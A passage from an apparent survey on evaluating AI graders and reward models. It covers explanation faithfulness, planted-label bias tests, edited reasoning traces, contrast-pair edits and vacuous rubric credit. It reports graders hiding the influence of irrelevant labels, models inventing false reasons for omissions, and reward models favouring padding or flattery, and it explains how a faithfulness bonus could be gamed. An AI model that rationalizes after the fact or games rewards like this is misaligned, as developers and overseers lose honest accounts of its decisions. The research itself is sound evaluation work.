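| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 42.3% |
| Human annotators | – | 82.7% |

The bottom row shows how well the method works. People presumably know which response their own reasons favour, so most of the remaining 17% is probably the inference model's error. These figures exclude Yoruba, where the inference model chose A for all 13 human explanations that said B was best in every respect.

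The same kind of error may explain part of the differences between graders. People who read a sample of 24 to 39 explanations per grader agreed with the inference model on 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations but only 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Claude Sonnet 4's explanations may just be harder for a small inference model to read, so the 16-point gap between Claude and Gemini doesn't show that Claude's verdicts have weaker support.

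The human readers found more support for the verdicts in the explanations than the inference model did. Working in English, Norwegian and Urdu, they read 390 graders' explanations without seeing the responses being graded. They recovered the grader's verdict from about 86% of the explanations and noted reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion in only 1.8%.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because an explanation can include the verdict itself. "Response B is better because today is Tuesday" would pass, although the reason is worthless. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore repeated the test after deleting every sentence with a word of preference or equality, such as "better" or "tie". Among explanations that still had text left, self-consistency fell from 70.7% to 64.3%. So the verdict could usually still be inferred from the graders' remaining sentences, though some of these, such as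 "Response B is more natural", come close to stating the winner.

### Well supported and still wrong

The inference model recovered the grader's verdict from 65.8% of explanations when that verdict disagreed with the person's, and from 76–77% when the two agreed. The human readers did about equally well in both cases, recovering 87% of the verdicts that disagreed with the person's and 85% of those that agreed. When the grader disagreed with the person, only 2% of its explanations pointed to the person's verdict instead, so someone who reads only the explanation gets almost no warning that the verdict is wrong.

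One pair of responses listed the selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred response A because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred response B because it kept to features that set a tool apart from its rivals, while A included benefits that any subscription software has. Each explanation supports its verdict, but they apply different standards. Many readers might agree with Gemini. Each label in the benchmark comes from a single annotator whose work someone else reviewed, so a "wrong" verdict is one that disagrees with that annotator.

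A verdict that follows from its explanation can also be wrong because the explanation contains a false statement, for example that response A gives the daily limits, or leaves out something important, such as the fact that A doesn't give them. The inference model can't detect either problem because it isn't given the responses. It checks only whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons, so a person or another program has to check those reasons against the responses.

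### Planting a label

The standard way to detect an unfaithful explanation is to add a cue that should not affect the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair they added invented labels, for example that response 1 dated from 2025 and response 2 from 1950, then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

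GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of the ELI5 pairs when that answer had the newer date and in 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. Labels about the author also affected the choices. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a person and the other as written by a language model, and 61% with the labels swapped. Some other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

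The explanations never mentioned any of the labels. They credited the winner with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

The share of explanations that mention the label should be above zero but below 100%, since a faithful explanation should leave out a label that made no difference. For the dates on ELI5, the smallest acceptable share is 15%. A shift of 30 points means GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. In each of those pairs, the labels must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, because without labels the grader would have given the same verdict both times. So at least 30 of the 200 explanations should have mentioned the date.

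*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six graders, most of them now old models, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. In the table, which shows some of the results, a positive shift favours the newer text or the educated author, and a negative shift in the last row favours the author labelled white.

| Grader | Task | Label | Shift in verdicts (points) | Explanations that mention it |
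|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Education | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Questions | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Questions | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Questions | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

Counting how often a grader mentions a label isn't a good measure of how much the label influences its verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku followed a label without mentioning it. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its totals. Some of its individual verdicts may still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals.

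A grader that uses the date and mentions it in its explanation is more faithful than one that uses it without mentioning it, but it is still using a ground that nobody gave it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that graders openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. A developer can find and correct an open bias more easily than a hidden one, but until then both give the policy the same training signal.

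In both experiments by Marioriyad's team, the prompt asked for the chosen response first and the reason second. If the graders followed that order, the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. The results show that graders justify their verdicts after the fact without naming the label, but not that graders that write their reasons first would do the same.

A planted label also tests only one influence at a time. If verdicts change and the explanations don't mention the label, some of those explanations are unfaithful. But a grader whose verdicts stay the same could still be relying on length or tone. And because a grader in training normally sees no label about the author, a developer can't use the size of these shifts to estimate how often its explanations leave something out in ordinary use.

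### Labels on equally good summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at what labels do to explanations as well as to verdicts. They call a grader cue-invariant if an irrelevant label changes neither. For verdicts, the condition is

P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

and measurable features of the explanation have to meet a similar condition. In most of the experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither was better. The labels said that one came from a language model and the other from an older type of summarising program. Five small open graders judged the pairs under five conditions: without labels, with the labels one way round, with the labels swapped, with an impressive but uninformative badge, and with swapped labels that the researchers corrected afterwards.

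After that correction, graders given a plain prompt changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. This looks like strong evidence that the labels drove the verdicts, though some of the changes may have come from asking again with new information, which a grader can treat as a sign that its first verdict was wrong.

The researchers also measured what share of the movement in verdicts, relative to the unlabelled condition, went towards the side the label favoured. With a plain prompt, this share was 1.00 for all five graders when the labels were the right way round, but about 0 when they were swapped. This result is harder to reconcile with graders that simply follow labels, since they should have done so in both cases. The share doesn't measure the size of the effect, and would be 1.00 even if the only movement had been one verdict shifting towards the favoured side.

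The explanations changed too, even when the verdict didn't. For those cases Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanation written with a label to the one written without, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text):

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported distances range from about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Under the paper's formula, these distances imply a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same pair of summaries. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Even a large distance wouldn't prove that the grader had invented new reasons, because a small change to a prompt can lead a model to word the same reasons differently.

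The most practical part of the study is a procedure that makes the grader collect its evidence first. It has three steps:

1. The grader writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, but gives no verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and gives a verdict, with a justification that refers to the notes.

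Under this procedure, the graders revised only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the researchers corrected the labels. When they saw no labels, they also called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs ties, which they almost never did with the plain prompt. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the graders calling more ties. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but it would be a drawback in training if the graders also called ties between responses that really differ.

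Notes fixed in advance can still be biased. The prompt template for this procedure puts the label next to each summary, so the label may already tilt the notes toward the summary it suggests is better. The study reports no confidence intervals and covers only summaries. Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A grader whose verdicts don't change with the labels could still base them on length and leave that out of its explanation.

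### Whether reasons written first are causes

If a grader writes its explanation before its verdict, the explanation can influence the verdict instead of only justifying it after the fact, but this order doesn't guarantee that it will. The grader computes P(v | x, e), the probability of the verdict v given the prompt x and the explanation e. If this probability were the same for every explanation the grader might write, the explanation would have no effect on the verdict.

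In practice, reasoning before giving a verdict usually affects the verdict. Reasoning first pushed the probabilities in Bai and colleagues' experiment close to 0% or 100%, and it made many of the graders that Feng and colleagues tested more stable.

Asking a grader for an explanation can change its verdicts without improving them. The *PRIMEAPE* experiments measured agreement with people by macro-F1, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. Asking for explanations raised agreement by 1.4 points when graders judged all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they judged each criterion separately. Among the seven graders that reliably returned a usable verdict, the changes were 0.0 points with one call and −2.0 points with separate judgments.

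The main objection to the argument is that the verdict may be fixed before the model writes the first word of its explanation. The model would then generate reasons to fit that verdict, and the final verdict would repeat the one already indicated in the explanation. The explanation would still help cause the final verdict, but the reasons in it wouldn't be why the response won.

Most of the evidence comes from models doing tasks other than grading. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained and tested models that follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a decision from a model's internal activations. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, the decision became readable during the reasoning. In a version trained to answer directly, it was readable as soon as the model had processed the prompt. So a decision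 can form while the model writes, at least on this task. Mendi and Bent also cite studies of question answering in which the final answer was already encoded before the reasoning began, or stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short. Whether a model reaches a verdict early probably depends on the model and on how hard the question is.

Probes can easily mislead. About 13% of the moments in the conversation data call for the assistant to speak, so a probe that always predicted "silent" would be right about 87% of the time. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning may also just detect that the model has already written its conclusion. Even if a probe can read the decision, the model may not be using the information that the probe reads.

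*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the internal activations of 41 models used as graders to find the earliest layer where an edit flips the verdict. The median was 58% of the way through the network's layers. But a model runs through all its layers for every token it writes, so this figure is a position within the computation of a single token and doesn't show whether the grader had settled the verdict before it wrote the explanation.

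Even if the grader has no verdict in mind when it starts writing, its explanation may leave out something that affected the verdict. Suppose the line about the pharmacist makes the grader look more closely for strengths in response B. It notices the daily limits, writes about them and then chooses B because of what it has written. The explanation supports the verdict and helped produce it, but it leaves out why B's strengths got more attention than A's.

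This also causes trouble for a definition of faithfulness that Tapwal and colleagues discuss before turning to cue invariance. On that definition, an explanation is faithful if knowing it doesn't change the probability of the verdict once the texts are fixed:

P(verdict | texts, explanation) = P(verdict | texts)

The definition is meant to rule out hidden influences. But suppose a grader sometimes writes first about the daily limits and then picks B, and sometimes writes first about seeing a doctor and then picks A. Knowing the explanation changes the probability of the verdict because the explanation affects which answer the grader picks. The definition would count these explanations as unfaithful for that reason.

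### Editing the reasons

A more direct test is to change the explanation and see whether the verdict changes. The clearest such experiment here uses general reasoning models, not graders. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. More than 99% of the answers included the expected item, which for the scientists was Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning, as if the model had written it, with an instruction to avoid Einstein and a reason. Some reasons were mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and others were absurd, such as hatred of humans.

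| Model | Expected item still listed, mild reason | Expected item still listed, absurd reason | Admits a mild reason | Admits an absurd reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The last two columns come from a follow-up question about why the item was missing. The models often made up a reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, instead of repeating the planted one. So an explanation requested after an answer can be false, even when reasoning written before the answer changed it a great deal. For a developer auditing a grader, this suggests keeping the original explanation instead of asking the grader later why it chose B.

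The experiment doesn't show that the reasons themselves mattered. Each inserted sentence also told the model what to leave out, and the models may have just obeyed that instruction. The absurd reason worked at least as well as the mild one in two of the three models and was only one point worse in the third, Qwen3-235B. Similarly, if someone edited a grader's explanation to end with "so A is better" and the verdict changed, that would show only that the grader copies the winner its explanation names.

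A more precise test would change a reason in the grader's notes and remove any statement of which response won. In the painkiller case, the grader might write that B gives the daily limits and A names the people who should ask a doctor. A researcher could delete the point about the limits, or replace it with a remark about B's layout, and then ask for the verdict. If the grader switches to A, the point about the limits affected the verdict. If it stays with B, it may not have used its notes, or it may have taken the limits from B's response, which is still in the prompt.

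Removing the explanation entirely also fails to show which reasons affected the verdict, or whether any particular reason did. With its reasoning mode off, the untrained Qwen3-8B in Mendi and Bent's experiments spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. But the model may simply behave differently in its two modes. Mendi and Bent therefore also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of having any reasoning there at all.

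### Training for faithfulness

Developers could also try to reward faithful explanations directly. Mendi and Bent did this for their conversation model by adding a bonus to the reward for correct decisions:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if the model's full reasoning leads to a different decision from a shortened version of it, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore scores 1.3 if the shortened reasoning leads to a different decision and 1 if it leads to the same one.

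The bonus made no clear difference to the quality of the decisions. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are no larger than those between runs of the same training with different random seeds. Mendi and Bent warn that comparing one run of each method can make chance look like an effect of the reward, which applies equally to graders.

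Part of the problem is that the training used GRPO, which gives no signal when every attempt at a prompt gets the same reward. If all the attempts end in the same wrong decision, the bonus can't help, because it multiplies a reward of 0. Training longer and on more varied attempts didn't raise performance beyond the same level.

The bonus also rewards a grader when shortening its explanation changes its verdict, whether or not the explanation is honest. If a painkiller comparison is easy, a faithful grader might see at once that B is better and report exactly why. It would earn no bonus, because shortening its explanation wouldn't change the verdict. A grader that first argued for A and then switched to B would earn more, even if the argument for A was only for show. A grader swayed by the pharmacist's label could earn the full bonus without mentioning the label.

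When Mendi and Bent trained the model to output the decision directly, its score without reasoning rose to 0.620. But when the same model reasoned first, it scored only 0.367, well below the 0.536 it had started with. Training a grader on verdicts alone could similarly make it more accurate but its explanations less useful.

None of this shows that training has made a grader's explanations faithful. A developer can explain part of the rating faithfully without such training by using code to compute it as a weighted sum of the grader's verdicts. The list of verdicts is then necessarily a faithful explanation of the total, though it doesn't explain why the grader reached those verdicts.

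## Changing one feature of a response to see whether the rating moves

A scalar reward model writes no explanation, so it gives no reasons to compare with a rubric. A developer can still find out what its ratings depend on by editing one feature of a response and having the model rate it again. This is called contrastive evaluation, and the two versions are a contrast pair. The method uses only ratings, so it works on every kind of grader, including those whose explanations leave things out. Planted labels apply the same principle to the text around the responses.

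### Relevant and irrelevant edits

A relevant edit changes something the stated grounds mention. For example, deleting the daily limits from response B should lower its rating from 8 to 5. Changing only what the grounds don't mention, such as B's wording, is an irrelevant edit and should leave the rating at 8.

A grader has to pass both tests, because it could pass just the rewording test by giving every response the same rating, or just the deletion test by lowering its rating after any edit.

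A fall of exactly 3 points makes sense only for a grader that uses the rubric's scale. A scalar reward model has its own scale, so researchers usually measure the gap between the response they edit and another response that they leave alone. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, call this gap the margin. For a prompt x, a response y⁺ that people chose and a response y⁻ that they rejected, it is

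m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

They then make an irrelevant edit to the chosen response, which gives a new version y′, and calculate

m′ = R(x, y′) − R(x, y⁻)

margin change = |m − m′|

flip = 1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0

Suppose people chose response B over response A, and a reward model rates B 1.5 and A 0.5. The margin is 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives B a 73% chance of winning. An editor then removes the bold headings from B, and its rating drops to 0.3. The margin falls by 1.2 to −0.2, which lowers B's chance of winning to 45% and flips the preference to A.

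The flip rate is the share of edits that produce a flip. It should be low for irrelevant edits, but a relevant edit can correctly cause a flip. Without the daily limits, B has 5 points against A's 7, so a grader that follows the rubric should switch to A. The formula also counts a flip when the reward model already scored the rejected response higher before the edit, even though the edit didn't change the preference. Measuring how often edits reverse a preference requires leaving those pairs out.

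Reward models can fail these tests and still look accurate on ordinary data. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of winning responses are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can get 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, which is higher than the roughly 70% accuracy of Ouyang and colleagues' reward models. Unlike label accuracy, an edit that changes only the length can distinguish a model that counts tokens from one that has learned what people value.

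### Reward models without the question

One drastic edit is to delete the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with four reward models for maths. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, each reward model chose the one it rated highest, and the researchers checked whether it was correct. They repeated the test without the question, and again with a question from a different problem. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems, for three of the reward models.

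| Reward model | Solutions per problem | Without a reward model | Question shown | Question deleted | Wrong question shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on whole solutions | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on separate steps | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

With the question removed from their input, the two Llama reward models still provided more than 70% of their usual improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent rather than whether it solves the problem.

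The last column complicates this conclusion. Both Llama models became useless when given the wrong question, so they do use the question when they have one. A written solution also tends to repeat the problem's numbers and what the problem asks for, so even a careful person could often mark it without seeing the question.

Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the ratings more than deleting the question altogether. This suggests a narrower reading, that the reward models detect contradictions but not missing information. Such a model might lower B's rating for giving ibuprofen's limit as paracetamol's, but not lower A's for giving no limits. The experiments cover only maths, and all four reward models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

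### Credit for missing content

Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that graders with a rubric also overlook missing content. In one example, a patient with a new stent asks how often they need follow-up appointments and whether that depends on where they live. One criterion requires the response to ask for the patient's location. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the grader marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, meaning credit for a criterion when the information or action it requires is absent.

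To measure this, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The table shows how often the grader still gave credit for the criterion.

| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
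| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect grader would score 0% and 100%. The right-hand column is a control for awards lost when an edit removes nothing the criterion needs. For GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used in training, deleting the required content removed only 11 percentage points more of the awards than deleting filler did. Some responses may have lacked the required content from the start, leaving GPT-5.5 nothing to delete, but the grader would have had no basis for giving those credit either.

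A single award like this can reverse the training signal for other responses. Suppose a GRPO group has two responses like B and two like A, with correct ratings of 8, 8, 7 and 7. The average is 7.5, so GRPO makes the B responses, which include daily limits, more likely. If the grader accepts "stick to the dose on the packet" in one of the A responses and raises that response's rating to 10, the average becomes 8.25. Both B responses are then below average, and GRPO makes them less likely.

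Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with each of the two graders. They then had a panel of three stronger models check the results, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. As training continued, the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. Requiring unanimity makes the panel strict, but that alone wouldn't cause the decline.

Their remedy is to ask the grader for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and to count only the lowest:

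credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the response contains the required information or action, and support measures whether there is evidence for it. A response that gives the wrong daily limit gets high coverage but low satisfaction. The response "Stick to the dose on the packet" should get low coverage, even if its satisfaction score is high.

The full method also rewrites and reweights the criteria during training. Qwen3-4B trained this way had an accuracy score of 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 when trained with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points. These gains are hard to judge because each comes from a single training run, and Dr. GRPO, a different variant of GRPO, reached 13.28 in the same comparison.

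### Testing stated reasons with edits

Although a scalar reward model gives no reasons, another model can suggest some for it, and edits can test them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to do this. Their explainer reads two responses that a reward model has rated and names features that may have raised the rating of the winner. A rewriting model then makes two edits for each feature:

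1. It adds the feature to the lower-rated response, which should raise that response's rating.
2. It removes the feature from the higher-rated response, which should lower that response's rating.

The explainer then trains on the results, learning to suggest features like those that passed both tests rather than those that failed.

In one example, a user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. A reward model gave 4.8 to a response whose numbered steps led to the wrong answer, v = 24, and 2.4 to a response that just stated v = 4, which is also wrong. The explainer suggested that the first response was rated higher because of its step-by-step explanation. Edits to the responses confirmed this. Adding steps to the short response raised its rating by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its rating by 3.6.

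Most suggestions did worse. The table shows results for one of the three reward models on 300 pairs of responses that were not in the explainer's training data. "Matches the winner" is the share of suggestions for which another model, given the suggested feature and both responses, picked the higher-rated response as the better fit.

| Source of the suggested reasons | Passes both edits | Matches the winner |
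|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Trained explainer (Qwen3-4B) | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Even the trained explainer's reasons failed at least one edit test more than half the time, though over 90% of them described the winning response better than the losing one. So an explanation can name a real feature of the winning response that isn't why it won. This is a reason to be wary of tests that check only whether someone can predict the verdict from the explanation.

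He and colleagues also used the explainer to look for features that raise ratings without improving the answer. They identified six from 50 pairs, including padding, firmer wording, repeating the user's details back, and stating a precise level of uncertainty. But a doctor may want an answer about drug interactions to state how certain it is, and a rubric could give points for that. Editing a response can't show by itself whether a feature is relevant, so the grounds have to specify which features are irrelevant before anyone can test whether they affect the rating.

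### True reasons that fail the test

An edit that addresses a stated reason for a decision can also leave the decision unchanged, even when that reason is true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows this with decisions that a program makes by exact rules and a language model then explains. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The model explains that the assets are too high, which is true, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, the program still refuses the application because of the home.

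Arunkumar's test changes only the facts named in an explanation of a refusal and keeps what the person asked for the same. The explanation passes if some change to those facts would lead to approval, so it must name at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. In six of the seven rule systems tested, naming any one reason was not enough in at least 95% of the cases where a request failed for two or more reasons. Of the model-written explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% still failed the test.

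The same problem affects graders that fail a response for breaking any one rule. Suppose a response breaks both the rule against regulated advice and the rule about preventing harm. If an editor removes the regulated advice, the response still fails because of the other violation. That doesn't prove the grader was wrong to cite the regulated advice. The editor has to fix each violation separately and then both together. A weighted sum avoids this because each criterion adds its own points.

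Arunkumar also asked three language models to judge the explanations, and the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those scores barely separated explanations that passed the test from those that failed (0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the question was whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 on the same scale and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

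A developer might therefore save money by asking a strong model to predict the result of an edit instead of making every edit. The developer would need to check the predictions against a sample of real edits, as the result for Qwen3.8-27B shows. That check is easier for housing rules than for most graders, because a program can compute the correct decision.

The explanations improved when the prompt asked for every rule that caused the refusal. For open models that had passed less than 90% of the time, this raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points. The same instruction may help models that write explanations for graders, although nobody tested that here.

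### Training on contrast pairs

If a reward model fails these tests, a developer can use contrast pairs to train it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome, which works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that should decide the rating, such as accuracy and relevance. Srivastava and colleagues call these causal attributes.
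2. The model takes an existing answer and rewrites it to make one of those qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The researchers take pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, and attach them to an unrelated question. These pairs get the label "tie".
4. An ordinary reward model rates all the new pairs, and the researchers keep those on which it is wrong or unsure.
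5. The final reward model trains on the original human preferences together with the remaining new pairs.

For the painkiller question, one pair would be response B and a copy of B without the daily limits, with a target probability of 1 that B wins. The method could then present the same two texts as answers to a question about pruning roses. Neither is any use to a gardener, so the target probability is 0.5. A standard loss for a target probability t, where P is the probability that the reward model gives, is

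−t × log P − (1 − t) × log(1 − P)

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when t = 1. When t = 0.5, the loss is smallest at P = 0.5, which happens only when both responses get the same rating.

Deleting the limits from B also shortens it, so a reward model could get the painkiller pair right just by preferring longer responses. The rose question checks for this, because the two texts still differ in length but should now receive equal ratings. A reward model that ignores the question will also get at least one of the two pairs wrong, since the texts are identical in both.

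The method's main attraction is that it doesn't need a list of irrelevant features, since nobody can write a complete one. But it depends on the language model choosing the right qualities. If that model includes a warm tone among the qualities of good medical advice, the training will teach the reward model to reward warmth more consistently. The reward model may also learn to ignore length only when both answers are off topic.

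The reported gains suggest that some of what the reward model learned in training carries over to the RewardBench benchmark. Average accuracy rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These are the largest improvements over the standard methods in the comparison, so the typical gain is smaller.

Liu and colleagues use contrast pairs in a different way, to decide how much the reward model should learn from each human preference. Before training, a program makes several irrelevant edits to each chosen response, for example by removing headings, repetition or flattering phrases. During training, the current reward model rates the original and edited versions, and the program combines the average margin change with the flip rate:

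s = average margin change + μ × flip rate

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here μ sets how much a flip counts. If the edits to a response change the margin by 0.3 on average and cause no flips, that preference gets a weight of 0.7. In the earlier example, removing B's headings changed the margin by 1.2, so the preference for B would get the minimum weight of 0.1. The reward model still learns a little from this preference, but less than from others with higher weights, because the preference seems to depend on the headings.

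The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. The benchmark's hard section contains pairs in which a response's appearance is a poor guide to its quality.

| Reward model | Training | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | With DynaCF weights | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
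| Qwen3-8B | With DynaCF weights | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

On hard pairs, the ordinary 4B model did worse than chance. The new weights brought it up to chance, which is a clear improvement, but it is still a poor grader for difficult cases. The extra ratings made training about 12% more expensive.

The weights have to change as the reward model learns. When the team calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4, compared with 69.0 for ordinary training. The untrained model hadn't yet learned the patterns that the edits were meant to test for.

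When Liu and colleagues trained on the edited responses as well as using them for the weights, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. This is compatible with the results for Crome, whose new pairs differ in a chosen quality or carry a tie label. The DynaCF pairs only replace the original response with the edited one and keep the same rejected response, so they may add little that wasn't already in the reward model's training data.

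### Edits that change too much

The most common objection to contrast pairs is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. Deleting the daily limits makes B shorter and perhaps less fluent. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the feature under test is whether the response asks which type of wave they mean. The rewriting model added this request to the poor response, replacing an odd question about water waves on the moon, and the rating rose by 2.5 points. When it removed the request from the good response, the rating fell by only 0.3. Much of the 2.5-point rise may have come from removing the question about the moon.

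Testing in both directions exposes problems like this, and so does a control edit of similar size. Fan and Yoon, for example, deleted generic statements as a control. Replacing the limits in B with filler of the same length shows whether the reward model was responding to length.

The model that writes the edits may also make other changes, such as tidying the grammar or adding phrases that the grader tends to rate highly, so a rewritten response can gain points whichever feature it was supposed to change. Reber and colleagues (2024), cited by He and colleagues, correct for this by rewriting each response twice. In the painkiller case, a model would first rewrite B without the daily limits and then rewrite that version to put them back. The researcher compares the two rewrites with each other, not the first rewrite with the original.

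Suppose the original B gets 1.5, a rewrite without the limits gets 0.9, and a second rewrite with the limits restored gets 1.8. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the limits add 0.6 to the rating, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.9. The first figure is lower because the polish from rewriting raised the first rewrite's rating, which hid part of the effect. That polish largely cancels out when both texts are rewrites.

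Using rules instead of a language model avoids this bias, but rules can't recognise what matters in an answer. Liu and colleagues accept an edit to an ordinary answer if at least 55% of its tokens overlap with the original. Only edits to maths and code have to keep every number. A rule that shortens a long answer could therefore delete the daily limits from B, and the program would still count the edit as irrelevant. If the reward model then correctly lowered its rating, the method would treat that as a fault and give the preference less weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information.

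The edits have to be checked, often by another language model. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated edits to 50 pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they changed the intended feature and left the rest alone. The averages were between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for random edits. But GPT-5-mini had written the edits it was rating, and GPT-4.1-mini comes from the same company. It would be more convincing to have a pharmacist check a few dozen edited answers about painkillers.

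Passing a set of tests is also weak evidence about edits that nobody tried. A reward model might ignore headings, length and flattery but still add points for the word "clinically". Open-ended suggestions, such as those from RewardExplainer, widen the search beyond a fixed list. Developers can also keep some kinds of edit out of training and use them only for testing, to see whether what the reward model learned generalizes.

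The evidence for such general learning is mixed. He and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which a rewriting model had added an appealing but irrelevant feature to the rejected response, then tested them on separate benchmarks. On RewardHackBench, this training raised one reward model's score from 70.2 to 78.7, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data. On JudgeBiasBench, the same model's score rose from 69.0 to 74.5 with the targeted pairs and to only 70.1 with ordinary data, so most of that gain came from the targeted pairs.

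Another way to find untested weaknesses is to have the reward model choose the best of many responses. The more responses there are, the more likely one is to have a rare feature that the model overrates. Srivastava and colleagues also used this test and report that Crome kept its advantage as the number of responses grew.

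## Whether graders give the reasons that people give

A grader can choose the same response as people do, but for a reason none of them had. Suppose that, of the responses about painkillers, three pharmacists prefer B because it gives the daily limits, and a grader prefers B because it uses bullet points. The grader's choice matches theirs, so it is correct by label accuracy. The grader's explanation supports its verdict, and is faithful if the bullet points decided it. But the same grader may well choose the wrong response when the one with bullet points lacks the daily limits.

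Several teams have compared graders' explanations with the reasons people wrote down for the same choices. Most of this work uses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of responses and commented on them. The graders usually get no rubric, so the comparison tests whether they come up with the same reasons on their own.

### Counting the reasons a grader recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a measure called rationale consistency. It works as follows:

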